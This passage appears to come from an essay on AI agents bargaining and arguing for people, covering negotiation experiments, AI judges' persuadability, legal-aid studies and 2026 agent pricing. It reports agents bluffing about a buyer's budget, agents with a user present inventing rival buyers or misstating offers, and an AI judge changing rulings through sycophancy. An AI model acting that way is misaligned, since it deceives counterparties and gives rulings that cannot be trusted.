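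*When LLM Agents Negotiate* concludes that a model's provider can matter more than its capability. But the experiments paired models from different providers only when both were flagships. The results therefore show that models of roughly similar standing can bargain very differently, but not that a weak model from one provider would beat a strong one from another.

The researchers also varied the agents' patience by telling both how much of its payoff each side would lose with every round of delay. In the matches between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, the buyer got about 67% of the surplus when it was much more patient than the seller and about 26% when it was much less patient. This difference of about 40 points is more than twice the 17 points that came from swapping the models. But the difference in patience was extreme, since the patient side lost 10% of its payoff per round and the impatient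 side lost 60%. With a smaller difference, the choice of model might have mattered more.

The paper also reports that patience accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how the surplus was divided, while capability accounted for 8%. These figures come from negotiations in which both sides used the same model, so they don't measure how much a strong agent gains against a weak one. All the factors in the analysis together explained only about 15% of the variation. Differences between providers, which the analysis did not include, probably account for much of the rest.

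A firm can make its agent bargain more patiently by telling it to act as though delay costs less than it really does. Seven of the nine models, when selling for firms that lost 30% per round, earned more if they were told the loss was only 10%. But in this experiment the other agent was also given the false figure as fact. A landlord who tried this would have to convince the tenant's agent that he was in no hurry.

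Training a model specifically to bargain can matter more than its general capability. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model with 30 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, to buy products from a simulated seller. After each negotiation it received a score. For a buyer's budget *B*, a seller's cost *C* below that budget, and a final price *P*, the score was:

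*R* = (*B* − *P*) / (*B* − *C*)

For example, a buyer with a budget of $50 who pays $35 for something that cost the seller $30 scores 0.75. A failed negotiation scores 0, and offering more than the budget scores −1.

Training raised the model's average score on products it had not seen from 0.01 to 0.77. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with its reasoning set to high, scored 0.40. When GPT-5.4 was the seller, the trained model scored 0.41 as the buyer, compared with 0.18 for GPT-5.4. The trained model also beat Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters.

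The trained buyer did better for its principal partly by risking more failed deals. Against a GPT-5.4 seller, it reached agreement in 75% of negotiations, while GPT-5.4 as the buyer reached agreement in 91%. If every possible deal had a surplus of $100, replacing GPT-5.4 with the trained buyer would raise the buyer's average gain from $18 to $41 and reduce the seller's from about $73 to $34. Their combined gain would fall by about $16. A principal could reasonably prefer the trained agent, but the efficiency defence of markets would count against it.

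Some of the trained agent's skill was bluffing. In one negotiation, it had a budget of $56 but told the seller it could "go no higher" than $30, and the seller accepted. A rule against false statements about a buyer's limit might remove some of the agent's advantage. When Liu and colleagues instructed the seller to refuse nearly all offers, the agent's score fell to 0.12, although a seller who does this will also lose sales.

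The trained model haggled only as a buyer and only over a single price, so it might do worse at negotiating a lease with several terms. But its success suggests that a tenant can't protect herself just by choosing a model that is good at most things. A landlord with hundreds of leases has more reason to pay for special training than a tenant with one, so unequal bargaining skill could persist even if everyone used equally capable general models.

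More reasoning is not a dependable substitute for a stronger model. Zhang and colleagues found that extra computation during a negotiation did not reliably improve results. In the supply-chain experiments, more reasoning helped GPT-5.2 reach agreements faster but did not change how it divided the surplus. In Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.35 to 0.40 with reasoning, but the score of gpt-oss-120b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, fell from 0.29 to 0.23.

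Opening offers may explain much of the difference between models. The trained buyer and Gemini both opened aggressively. Cosentino and colleagues also found that opening offers largely set the final terms. They had the agents state what they would give up and what they wanted in return before each offer, but this didn't make the final agreements more efficient.

### How much do the principal's instructions matter?

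In the experiments by Imas, Lee and Misra, results depended heavily on who wrote an agent's instructions. Project Deal found little sign of this, and Anthropic acknowledges the tension. Agents whose users told them to bargain hard were not significantly more likely to sell an item and did not pay significantly less when buying. They sold items for about $6 more each, but their users had asked for about $26 more in interviews, and the effect of the instructions was no longer significant once Anthropic took this into account.

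The two findings are easier to reconcile if we separate instructions about tone from instructions about numbers and strategy. Anthropic tested whether people had asked for an aggressive style, but not whether some had better plans. A principal also gives her agent an asking price, and the aggressive sellers' higher asking prices accounted for nearly all of their extra $6. Some of those sellers may have owned better things, but the supply-chain results suggest that numbers matter, since changing the patience figure in the prompt had a large effect. Telling the agent "Ask for $1,700 and don't go above $1,800 this week" may help the tenant more than telling it "be tough".

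Whether models or instructions matter more also depends on how much each differs between the two sides. Project Deal compared a company's best model with its smallest, while its interviews probably made people's instructions more alike than they would otherwise have been. If the tenant and landlord had similar models but only one of them knew how to brief an agent, the instructions could easily matter more.

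### From experiments to deployed agents

In most of these experiments the agents received their instructions at the start and then worked alone. Real users often check in, ask questions and approve the final deal. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models to see whether this involvement matters. In each negotiation, both sides used the same model. In some, one agent could consult a user, and in others it had only a written description of what the user wanted.

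The side with a user earned 13.7% more on average, but the gain ranged from 35.8% in a simple sale to nearly zero in two games where the agents divided several kinds of items. The average gain was 7.0% when the user took part only in a conversation before the negotiation, and it disappeared when the user gave only replies such as "I'll leave it to you". A principal with time to brief and supervise an agent may therefore have an advantage that tests with fixed instructions don't measure.

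A capable model, GPT-5.6 Terra, simulated the users in this experiment and may have given better advice than most people would. In *Choose Your Agent*, real people who could change or ignore a model's suggestions did worse than those who let it act for them. It is therefore unclear whether an ordinary tenant would gain by staying involved.

Agents with a user also committed misconduct against the other side, such as inventing rival buyers or misstating earlier offers, roughly twice as often as agents without one. A test that recorded only prices would have missed this misconduct, because it did not correlate with the payout. For the same reason, Pan and colleagues see it as a failure rather than a successful tactic.

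Companies also put limits on their agents that researchers often leave out. Commercial purchasing systems may check offers against a database of costs, apply approval rules and ask a person to sign the contract. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* left out such safeguards to study how the models behaved. These safeguards would stop many of the loss-making deals that weak models accepted, but they would do less to stop a strong agent from getting a better price within the permitted range.

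The stronger model's advantage can be smaller still when a party has other options. In the supply-chain experiments, an agent that walked away got nothing, like a tenant with nowhere else to go. If a similar flat is available nearby, the tenant and landlord bargain over only $130 a month instead of $300. If the better model still moved 17% of this surplus from one side to the other, it would be worth about $22 a month instead of $51.

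A difference of $22 a month is modest for one household, and the experiments can't show whether today's rental agents would produce it. But a landlord who gained that much on each of 500 flats would collect an extra $132,000 a year, which would easily pay for a better model and probably for training one to bargain. Each tenant would lose $264 a year, and if the tenants are like the participants in Project Deal, many would think their rent was fair.

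## How much does the side with the stronger advocate gain before a judge?

A tenant can refuse to sign a lease she dislikes, but she has to accept a judge's ruling, so the judge is supposed to decide on the merits, regardless of which side has the better advocate. Experiments with AI judges and field studies of human lawyers show how far judges fall short of that standard.

### Unequal advocates before an AI judge

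Suttle and Lillis took five of their 15 split appeals from each country. The advocates were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case, under instructions to stay faithful to the facts. In each trial, an AI judge read the facts, the legal question and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and named the winner. The researchers ran about 24,000 trials with 20 judges, some of which were the same model given more or less time to reason.

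The trials placed the advocates on either side at random, so the merits of the cases cancel out. Suppose a judge ignored the arguments and always favoured the same party in a given case. Each advocate would represent that party about half the time, so each would win about half its trials. If one advocate wins much more than half, the judge must be responding to its arguments. For two advocates that win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of their *n* trials against each other, Suttle and Lillis define the judge's persuadability as:

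persuadability = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials and the other wins 25, persuadability is 0.25, the difference between the stronger advocate's 75% win rate and an even 50%. The measure runs from 0, when the advocates win equally often, to 0.5, when one always wins. If the party with the weaker advocate swapped advocates with its opponent, its chance of winning would rise by twice the persuadability. In this example, it would rise by 50 percentage points, from 25% to 75%.

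All 20 judges were persuadable to some extent. Averaged over every pair of advocates, the stronger one won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. When the strongest advocate met the weakest, usually GPT-5.1 against GPT-4o, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. The averages are slightly too high because they count every gap between two advocates as positive, even one that arises by chance. With about 100 trials for each pair, a judge who tossed a coin would produce an average of about 54% instead of 50%, but even the lowest average was 58%.

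Suppose the tenant's dispute over her $1,500 deposit were as close as these appeals. If both sides had equally good agents, she would have an even chance of winning, worth $750. If she had the weakest of the four advocates and the landlord the strongest, her chance would be worth about $550 before the least persuadable judge and about $140 before the most persuadable one.

These figures probably overstate the advantage in routine disputes, because a competent judge should get an easy case right whatever the advocates write. They also measure how much advocates influence decisions, and a judge who follows the better argument in a case that could reasonably go either way has not necessarily made a mistake. But the losing party might well have won with the other side's advocate.

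### Why a judge may be hard to sway

A low persuadability score can mean that a judge understands the case well enough to form its own view. It can also mean that the judge can't tell a good argument from a bad one, so its rulings are nearly random and a better advocate gains little. The second explanation seems to fit the least persuadable judge in the experiment, OpenAI's small GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning.

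Suttle and Lillis used further tests to tell the two kinds of judge apart. They reran the trials between GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 with the parties and their arguments in the opposite order, which should make no difference to a judge that understands the case. They also had each judge decide the cases without any arguments, then showed it GPT-5.1's argument for the side it had ruled against. A judge with a view of its own should usually stick to its ruling. The table gives the results for five of the judges.

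| Judge | Strongest advocate's win rate against the weakest | Rulings that changed when the order was reversed | Rulings that changed after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

The top three rows are for the versions with more reasoning, and Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro in the last two columns.

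GPT-5 nano looks like the most independent judge only if the first column is read alone. It changed more than half its rulings when the arguments swapped places, about as often as if it had ruled at random, and most one-sided arguments swayed it. When given both sides, it seems to have been swayed about equally by each. DeepSeek-chat could tell the arguments apart but was easily swayed by the better one. The three large models at the top mostly kept their own positions, but the strongest advocate still beat the weakest between two and three times as often as it lost.

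A court choosing an AI judge therefore needs to know both how persuadable the judge is and whether it gives the same ruling when irrelevant details change. Reversing the order of the parties' arguments changed at least 11% of rulings for every judge, and eight of the 20 consistently favoured either the first or the second party. A court could catch these changes cheaply by running the judge twice, once in each order, and sending any case with two different answers to a person. The stronger advocate would still have an advantage, since a judge can prefer the better-written argument whether it comes first or second.

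The one-sided test also suggests that if the tenant filed no argument, a judge like Gemini would usually keep to its own reading of the facts, while one like DeepSeek-chat would usually adopt the landlord's.

### Better law or better writing?

A strong advocate may win by raising a legal point that the judge would otherwise have missed, or by making the same points more convincingly. Only a new point is likely to improve the decision.

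To separate the two, Suttle and Lillis had the advocates write another set of arguments after reading a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. If weak advocates lose because they miss good points, the summary should narrow the gap. The average gap narrowed for 14 of the 20 judges, but the change was usually small and never statistically significant. The researchers then matched GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 against copies of themselves, giving the summary to only one copy. The copy with the summary won more often in all eight match-ups, with win rates from 51% to 68%, and GPT-4o, the weaker advocate, benefited more.

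Judges were usually less persuadable in the Irish cases than in the American ones. Language models probably know less Irish law, so their legal arguments should differ less in quality there, while their fluency should differ about as much as in the American cases. This pattern suggests that judges respond to legal content as well as fluency, although the difference between countries was statistically significant in only about a third of the comparisons.

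Suttle and Lillis conclude that content plays some part, but they can't say how large. Most of the stronger advocate's advantage remained when both sides had summaries of the best arguments, so giving the tenant's agent such a list may not help her much. The remaining advantage may not be only style, because choosing which point to lead with and applying it closely to the facts are also legal skills.

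The judges also differed in how the number of arguments affected their decisions. Gemini 3 Pro tended to favour the side that made fewer separate arguments, while Alibaba's Qwen models favoured the side that made more. A landlord with many cases could learn which model the court uses and write for it, but a tenant with one case has no such opportunity.

To see whether people would agree with the AI judges, Suttle and Lillis had two law graduates read 180 pairs of arguments, each pair for the same side of the same case, and pick the one more likely to persuade a judge. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 pairs, barely more than guessing would produce. Both rated GPT-5.1 highest overall, as the AI judges did, but neither put GPT-4o last, which the AI judges consistently did. The AI judges may be responding to something that lawyers don't value, or they may be detecting real weaknesses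 that the graduates missed. The graduates agreed too little with each other to settle which. A comparison with experienced judges would be more useful, but Suttle and Lillis leave that to later research.

### What human lawyers change

The AI advocates all worked from the same agreed facts. A human lawyer also finds documents, questions witnesses, negotiates and makes sure that someone attends the hearing, so a difference in strength between human advocates can change which facts reach the judge.

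The effect of having a lawyer is hard to measure because people with lawyers differ in other ways from people without them. Someone organised enough to find a lawyer may also be better at gathering evidence, and lawyers may turn down weak cases. In *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, Greiner and Pattanayak (2012) reviewed dozens of earlier American studies of civil representation and trusted only two, both of which had assigned legal help at random.

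One of the two was an experiment in Manhattan's housing court, reported in *The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants* (Seron, Van Ryzin and colleagues, 2001). In 1993 and 1994, legal aid staff recruited poor tenants who were waiting in line to answer claims for unpaid rent. A sealed envelope determined whether each tenant would be offered help. Of the 134 tenants assigned help, 32% had a judgment against them, compared with 52% of the 134 in the control group. The effect of having a lawyer was probably larger than this gap, because only 56% of the tenants assigned help got one. Seron and colleagues put the figures at 22% for tenants with a lawyer and 51% for tenants without.

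Most of the lawyers were volunteers from corporate firms who knew little housing law, but experienced legal aid staff supervised them closely. The staff said the lawyers worked out how much rent the tenant owed, chased missing welfare payments and won rent reductions for repairs the landlord had not made. Attendance also mattered, since 28% of the control group defaulted or failed to appear, compared with 16% of the group assigned help. But the staff had chosen tenants they thought a lawyer could help, so the average tenant might have gained less.

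New York later began to offer free lawyers to low-income tenants. *The Effects of Legal Representation on Tenant Outcomes in Housing*, by Cassidy and Currie, used the programme's gradual introduction to estimate its effects between 2016 and 2019. Tenants who gained lawyers were less likely to lose possession of their homes in court and owed less. Princeton University (2022) reports that court-ordered back rent fell by 85%. The fall in evictions actually carried out was statistically significant in areas with larger shares of non-citizens and non-white residents, but not in the full sample.

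These housing cases mostly compared having a lawyer with having none. *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (Anderson and Heaton, 2012) comes closer to the question of unequal advocates, because all the defendants it compares had lawyers. Since 1993, Philadelphia has assigned every fifth murder defendant who can't afford a lawyer to its public defenders, and the rest to private lawyers whom judges appoint. Assignment by turn is nearly as good as random assignment for comparing the two groups, because it doesn't depend on the strength of the case.

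Anderson and Heaton studied 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005 and found that public defenders reduced their clients' murder conviction rate by 19% compared with appointed lawyers. Public defenders also reduced the chance of a life sentence by 62% and the expected time in prison by 24%. The total number of charges on which defendants were found guilty did not change, which suggests that the public defenders' clients were often convicted of lesser crimes rather than acquitted.

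The difference probably had more to do with preparation than with eloquence. The defenders were salaried, worked in pairs, and had investigators and their own budget for experts. Appointed lawyers had to ask a judge for money to hire an expert, and received a flat $2,000 for preparing a case that went to trial. In federal murder cases where prosecutors could have sought the death penalty but did not, lawyers spent a median of 436 hours on preparation. For that many hours, $2,000 comes to less than $5 an hour. Judges and juries in Philadelphia evidently did not make up for what the appointed lawyers left undone, even with a defendant's life at stake.

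### When lawyers made no clear difference

Greiner and Pattanayak ran an experiment with the Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, a student-run office that represented people in disputes over unemployment benefits. They randomly chose which of 207 claimants would get an offer of help. Of those who got one, 76% won, compared with 72% of those who did not. The difference could easily have been chance. Their estimates were consistent with an offer lowering the win rate by as much as 6 percentage points or raising it by as much as 16. The upper limit fell to 9 points after they adjusted for the claimants' backgrounds.

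The offer slowed cases down, from an average of 37 days to 53, which hurts claimants waiting for benefits that the state wrongly refused. About 39% of the claimants without an offer found a representative elsewhere, so the experiment compared a group with more representation to a group with less, not to a group with none. Greiner and Pattanayak found that actually having a representative also slowed cases down, but their estimate of how representation affected the chance of winning was too imprecise to be useful.

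Another experiment in a Massachusetts housing court also found no significant effect. Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy (2012), in *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?*, randomly offered some tenants facing eviction full representation and referred the others to a programme that provided a lawyer for the day. The experiment therefore compared full help with limited help, and doesn't show that tenants can manage with none.

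### Can the judge make up the difference?

The procedure in the unemployment hearings may explain why the students made so little difference. Before a hearing, a state employee interviewed both sides and collected the documents. The judge then went through the file, questioned each witness before anyone else did, and let both sides add facts and cross-examine. A claimant who didn't know which facts mattered could still win by answering the judge's questions truthfully.

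But Greiner and Pattanayak think the result probably also depended substantially on who phoned the Bureau. Those claimants seem to have been unusually capable or to have had unusually strong cases. Even without an offer, they won 65% of the appeals they brought themselves, compared with 47% for such appeals across the state. The disputes may also have been simple enough to need little expertise. The experiment can't separate these explanations, so it gives only modest support to the idea that a good judge can replace a good advocate.

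The Massachusetts housing court also did some of the work itself, through housing specialists who mediated forcefully between landlord and tenant and could also investigate, according to *Randomized Evaluation*, a set of slides by Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy. In the Manhattan experiment, the court's help came mainly from the judges. The court sent all the cases to three judges known for fairness and willingness to help people without lawyers, but tenants still did much worse without an offer of outside help. A patient judge can explain the procedure but is unlikely to phone the welfare office about a missing payment.

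These studies suggest that a court reduces the effect of unequal advocates more by gathering evidence itself than by listening sympathetically. The comparison is rough, because the courts handled different disputes and the experiments offered different kinds of help. But the results with AI judges fit this pattern. Replacing DeepSeek-chat with Gemini 3 Pro would cut the strongest advocate's win rate against the weakest from 90% to 67%, a large improvement but still well short of even. And if the tenant's agent never asks for the landlord's repair log, even an excellent judge can't weigh its contents unless the court requests the log.

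A judge can do much of this without taking a side. If she orders the landlord to produce the repair log and puts the same questions to both parties, she is helping to build the record and so gives up part of Fuller's division of labour, but she still has no position to defend.

The difficulty grows when the judge starts to write the tenant's arguments. Suppose the floor was already 20 years old, and the tenant's agent fails to argue that the landlord can claim only what an old floor was worth. If the judge notices this and raises it at the hearing, the landlord can answer, and he loses only the benefit of his opponent's mistake. But if she first mentions it in her ruling, he has had no chance to test it. When the gap between the agents is wide, she ends up both arguing the tenant's case and judging it, a double role that Fuller thought impossible.

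AI judges could have similar trouble. In a variant of the one-sided test, Suttle and Lillis showed each judge its own earlier ruling along with the opposing argument. OpenAI's models then changed their rulings less often than when they saw only the argument, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its rulings 55% of the time, up from 11%. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whoever it is talking to. The parallel is loose because these judges had written rulings, not arguments for a party. But the result gives a court some reason to have a separate model draft the tenant's missing arguments, and to show them to the landlord before the judge reads them.

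Help from the judge also weakens the adversary system excuse. If the landlord's agent gives a misleading account of the leak and the judge has to correct it because the tenant's agent can't, the landlord's agent has only given her one more thing to investigate. If she doesn't notice that the account is misleading, probably nobody else will.

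## Who has access to capable agents in 2026?

People's access to capable agents affects how often a weak agent lets a misleading account stand. By December 2026, an agent that shops, chases refunds and looks for flats costs as little as $20 a month, and many people without lawyers are using AI to bring lawsuits. Richer users can still buy more and faster help, and AI seems to have done least for people who are sued.

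### What $20 and $500 buy

OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, on 29 September 2026. A Dot works through the accounts its user connects. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, it can look for a cheaper internet plan, start a refund request when a shop cuts the price of a recent purchase, or watch for flats within a budget. At first, individuals needed a Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month. On 2 December OpenAI added Dots to the $20 Plus plan, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*.

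The table combines OpenAI's descriptions with those in Toolradar's *ChatGPT Pricing 2026* (2026), which compared the plans in September. OpenAI has released newer models since then.

| ChatGPT plan | Monthly price | Includes a Dot? | What else the money buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | No | A weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna in September) |
| Go | $8 | No | The same model, with higher limits |
| Plus | $20 | Since 2 December | A stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol in September) and control over how long it reasons |
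| Pro 100 | $100 | Since 29 September | Pro models and more usage |
| Pro 200 | $200 | Since 29 September | More usage than Pro 100 |
| Pro 500 | $500 | Since 29 September | The most usage, and the fastest mode |

For one tenant, moving from an $8 monthly plan to a $20 one probably matters more than moving from $20 to $500. The $20 plan gives her a better model and an agent that can act for her, where the $8 plan gives her a chatbot that can only advise. In the supply-chain experiments, the stronger model's advantage over the weaker one was the equivalent of $22 to $51 a month on her lease. If the plans differ by as much as those models did, she could subscribe for one month, negotiate a year's rent and save at least $264 over the year for $20. If she misses this saving, it is more likely because she doesn't know that her free model bargains badly than because she can't afford the $20.

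A landlord with 500 flats can make better use of the expensive plans. According to OpenAI's *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, only Pro 500 includes Ultrafast, the fastest mode, and buying extra credits on a cheaper Pro plan does not unlock it. Speed adds little to a single exchange about rent, but it helps someone who wants to test many lines of argument before a hearing. The number of agents a user has may soon depend on price too. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*, reports that each Pro user got one Dot at launch, and that OpenAI planned to sell more and eventually let users assign work to teams of them.

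*Agentic Inequality* predicts this pattern, in which nearly everyone gets a basic system and those who pay more get better planning, greater reliability and more agents. It also suggests that a "good-enough tier" may serve most everyday purposes if the benefits of a better model taper off. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, wouldn't necessarily change this pattern. The paper points out that running them still takes computing power and engineering skill, and large organisations have more of both.

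### How long does an early lead last?

Wealthier users got Dots about nine weeks before Plus subscribers did. OpenAI often releases features to its higher-paying customers first, and Forlini reports that cost also contributed to this delay. The head of ChatGPT's consumer business had called Dots "compute-heavy" and said that wider access would require a breakthrough in efficiency. OpenAI then began sending different tasks to different models instead of using its most expensive one, GPT-6 Astra, for everything. OpenAI says a newer model, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the harder everyday tasks in the company's own test, which include booking classes and ordering groceries.

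Computing costs therefore restricted access, as *Agentic Inequality* expects, but only briefly. But cheap access may not last. Forlini cites a report that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion this year, so the company may eventually need to charge more or offer less. It has already reduced the usage included in its $200 plan without lowering the price.

Access has depended on country as well as income. Dots were unavailable in the European Economic Area, Britain and Switzerland until December, and Forlini suggests that strict privacy laws may be the reason. Meta's rival agent, Muse, can book, buy and negotiate for its user (Constantin 2026, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent*). Free Press Journal's *Meta Muse India Pricing Tipped* reported in the autumn that Muse was available in only four countries, with limited free access, while people in India were on a waiting list. *Agentic Inequality*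 raises the concern of a more lasting gap, in which governments let companies export only weaker agents.

### Having an account and using it well

Prices show who could buy an agent, but not who uses one or benefits from it. *Agentic Inequality* cites research showing that ChatGPT spread much faster in low- and middle-income countries than earlier, more technical AI tools did. The paper attributes this to the ease of typing a request in ordinary language. But it says researchers still need to measure how many people use agents at each income level, and how much better premium agents perform than free ones.

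Fee waivers in American federal courts offer indirect evidence about income, because people who can't afford the filing fee may ask for one. *The New Pro Se* found that, among people suing without a lawyer, the share with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT's release to 35.9% afterwards, while the average number of lawsuits filed without a lawyer rose from 4,152 to 6,423 per quarter. Multiplying the shares by the totals gives an increase of about 31% in lawsuits with a fee waiver and about 72% in those without one. If AI caused the growth, it helped poor people get into court, but it helped people with somewhat more money to a greater extent.

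Most of the new users are not habitual litigants. *The New Pro Se* found that, among freely drafted complaints, 79% of those with signs of AI writing came from people who had not appeared in its sample before, compared with 70% of the rest. *Agentic Inequality* predicts that technical skill will matter less as AI becomes easier to use, and this seems to be happening with writing complaints. Winning is harder than writing a complaint, and courts dismissed 61.1% of the complaints that looked AI-written, compared with 53.6% of the others.

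Shah and Levy (2026) note in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* that language models have often helped less able workers most, for example in writing and customer service, but that studies of software development and entrepreneurship are exceptions. Someone running her own lawsuit may be more like an entrepreneur than a customer service worker, since she has no manager or standard procedure to help her decide which of the model's suggestions to ignore.

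### When only one side turns up

Debt collection shows what can happen when one side is organised to sue in bulk and the other rarely responds. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that defendants respond in only 6% of debt collection cases in the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, the largest trial court in the United States. When they don't respond, the creditor can ask for a default judgment, which it wins without a contest. Court staff check up to 30,000 of these requests by hand each year. The paper estimates that the court may still grant more than a thousand default judgments in error each year, and these can lead to deductions from people's wages.

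The creditor's advantage in these cases is that it has a routine for suing thousands of people, most of whom do nothing in response. It hardly needs a better model than the defendant's to win. AI could add to this advantage by making small debts worth suing over. If a company expects to collect an average of $150 from each lawsuit over a certain kind of debt, and each lawsuit costs $200, it won't sue. If AI cuts the cost to $120, the company will sue everyone who owes that kind of debt, and most of them won't answer.

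According to the paper, debt buyers, which buy and collect unpaid debts, may use AI to file more cases. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* cites evidence from state courts that corporate creditors already use AI. It also attributes most of the predatory lawsuits that aim to win by default to a handful of companies.

As a remedy, the researchers tested an AI tool that helps court staff review the requests. In an experiment, people using it were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than people without it. That is a useful gain, but the time saved would disappear if creditors filed a quarter to a third more cases. Reviewers also see only what the creditor has filed, so they may notice that the sums don't add up but are unlikely to learn that the defendant has already paid.

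The invisible hand argument can't excuse an exaggerated claim in these cases, because about 94% of defendants never reply.

### People who sue without a lawyer

AI has made a more visible difference to people who want to start a lawsuit. Shah and Levy studied civil cases in American federal courts, excluding those brought by prisoners. From 2005 to 2022, people without lawyers accounted for a steady 11% or so of these cases, an average of 23,210 a year. In the 2025 fiscal year they accounted for 16.8%, or 41,490 cases. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports another 29,323 for 2026 by May.

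Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs without lawyers. The number of cases in which only the plaintiff had no lawyer rose from an average of 19,705 a year to 39,167, while the number in which only the defendant had none fell from 4,650 to 3,896. Most debt cases go to state courts, so these figures don't show what is happening to defendants in Los Angeles. But they suggest that cheap drafting mainly helps people who have already decided to go to court.

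The growth was also concentrated in cases where writing a clear account of the facts is much of the work, such as civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure. It was almost absent from patent and securities cases. Shah and Levy explain this with a simple model of when a lawyer is worth the money. Let *R* be what a person expects to recover with a lawyer, *S* what she expects to recover alone, and *c* the cost to her of the effort of doing it herself. The value of a lawyer to her is then:

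*V* = (*R* − *S*) + *c*

She hires one if *V* is at least the lawyer's fee. Suppose she expects to recover $3,000 with a lawyer who charges $2,000, or $1,500 alone by putting in $800 worth of effort. *V* is $2,300, so she hires the lawyer and expects to come out $1,000 ahead. Now suppose AI raises what she can recover alone to $1,700 and cuts the effort to $500. *V* falls to $1,800, so she does without the lawyer and expects to come out $1,200 ahead.

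AI has made her $200 better off, but she now expects to recover much less from the court, and her opponent faces a weaker advocate. Cheap AI can therefore benefit its users while widening the gap in the courtroom. For someone who could never have paid the $2,000, AI only narrows the gap. This second group is probably larger, since the number of cases brought with lawyers has barely changed.

Among federal cases that ended within 180 days, people without lawyers still won outright less than 1% of the time. But clear losses fell from 19% to 13%, while settlements rose from about 20% to 23% and dismissals from 60% to 63%. Because there were many more cases, settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, so several hundred more people each quarter reached an agreement with an opponent they might otherwise never have sued. Some of these settlements may have been worth very little,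 and these court records don't show their terms.

Levy told MLex, for *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, that people without lawyers still win so rarely that it is unclear whether they have gained access to justice in any substantive sense. Their record was already poor before AI. ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets* cites an earlier study that found plaintiffs without lawyers lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017.

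AI also introduces errors. By April 2026, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, had counted more than 1,200 cases in which courts penalised people for using false information from AI, about 800 of them in the United States, according to OPB's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026). Lawyers make these mistakes too, and a federal court ordered one in Oregon to pay $109,700. In *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (Lee, 2026), mortgage-industry lawyers said that recent lawsuits from people without lawyers were full of invented citations and arguments that courts had already rejected.

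### Is AI really the cause?

Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused the surge, because everyone gained access to the same models at the same time, which left no unaffected group for comparison. Georgetown Law's response offers two other explanations. One is economic distress, since people who fall behind on their debts get sued and can't afford lawyers. The other is that federal agencies have cut back on enforcing consumer and civil rights law, which leaves people to bring their own cases.

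The first explanation fits the figures poorly because it predicts more defendants without lawyers, whereas their number fell. The second predicts more plaintiffs without lawyers and may explain part of the large increase in 2025. But the share of cases brought without lawyers had already reached 14.5% in the 2024 fiscal year, before most of those cuts.

The text of the complaints is more direct evidence, though hard to interpret. Shah and Levy ran a commercial AI detector on 1,600 federal complaints, including some by lawyers. It flagged one of the 800 written before 2023 and 18% of those from early 2026. In state courts, Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that, among the complaints its researchers examined from Santa Clara County, the share with signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area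 Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* gives a similar figure for San Francisco and notes that both figures exclude debt collection.

The Stanford researchers also found that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. They therefore calibrated their own estimate against filings whose invented citations had revealed the use of AI. The exact percentages remain doubtful, but several measures rose from almost nothing, which would be hard to explain without AI.

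### Courts and regulators with more to read

Equality between the parties is of little use if the judge has no time for either of them. By the second quarter of 2025, cases involving people without lawyers were generating 158% more docket entries per federal court in their first 180 days than before AI. Each entry records a filing, an order or some other step that takes up some of the court's time. The increase came from both more cases and more entries per case.

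Cases are not taking longer to finish, so the courts have coped so far. But only Congress can add federal judges, and the judiciary's interim guidance forbids judges to use AI to draft opinions. *Agentic Inequality* warns that technology may change faster than institutions can adapt, and here the rules let the parties speed up but not the judge. Justice Susan Griffin of British Columbia's Court of Appeal warned in October 2026 that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to AI filings (Mach, 2026).

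Regulators have the same difficulty. In *The "Inequality of Arms" Problem*, Etherington (2026) writes that people on both sides of a complaint can now produce long legal arguments within minutes, while the regulator must still consider each one fairly. She calls this an inequality of arms between the parties and the regulator. She advises narrowing the issues early, setting reasonable page limits and relying on evidence instead of polish.

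That advice is sensible, but it takes away some of what AI gave the weaker party. A tenant who could never write a formal letter can now send one that reads like a lawyer's, but officials are learning to give such letters less weight. Her photograph of the leak counts as much as before, but a busier judge is less likely to ask for the landlord's repair log unprompted.

### Do falling prices close the gap?

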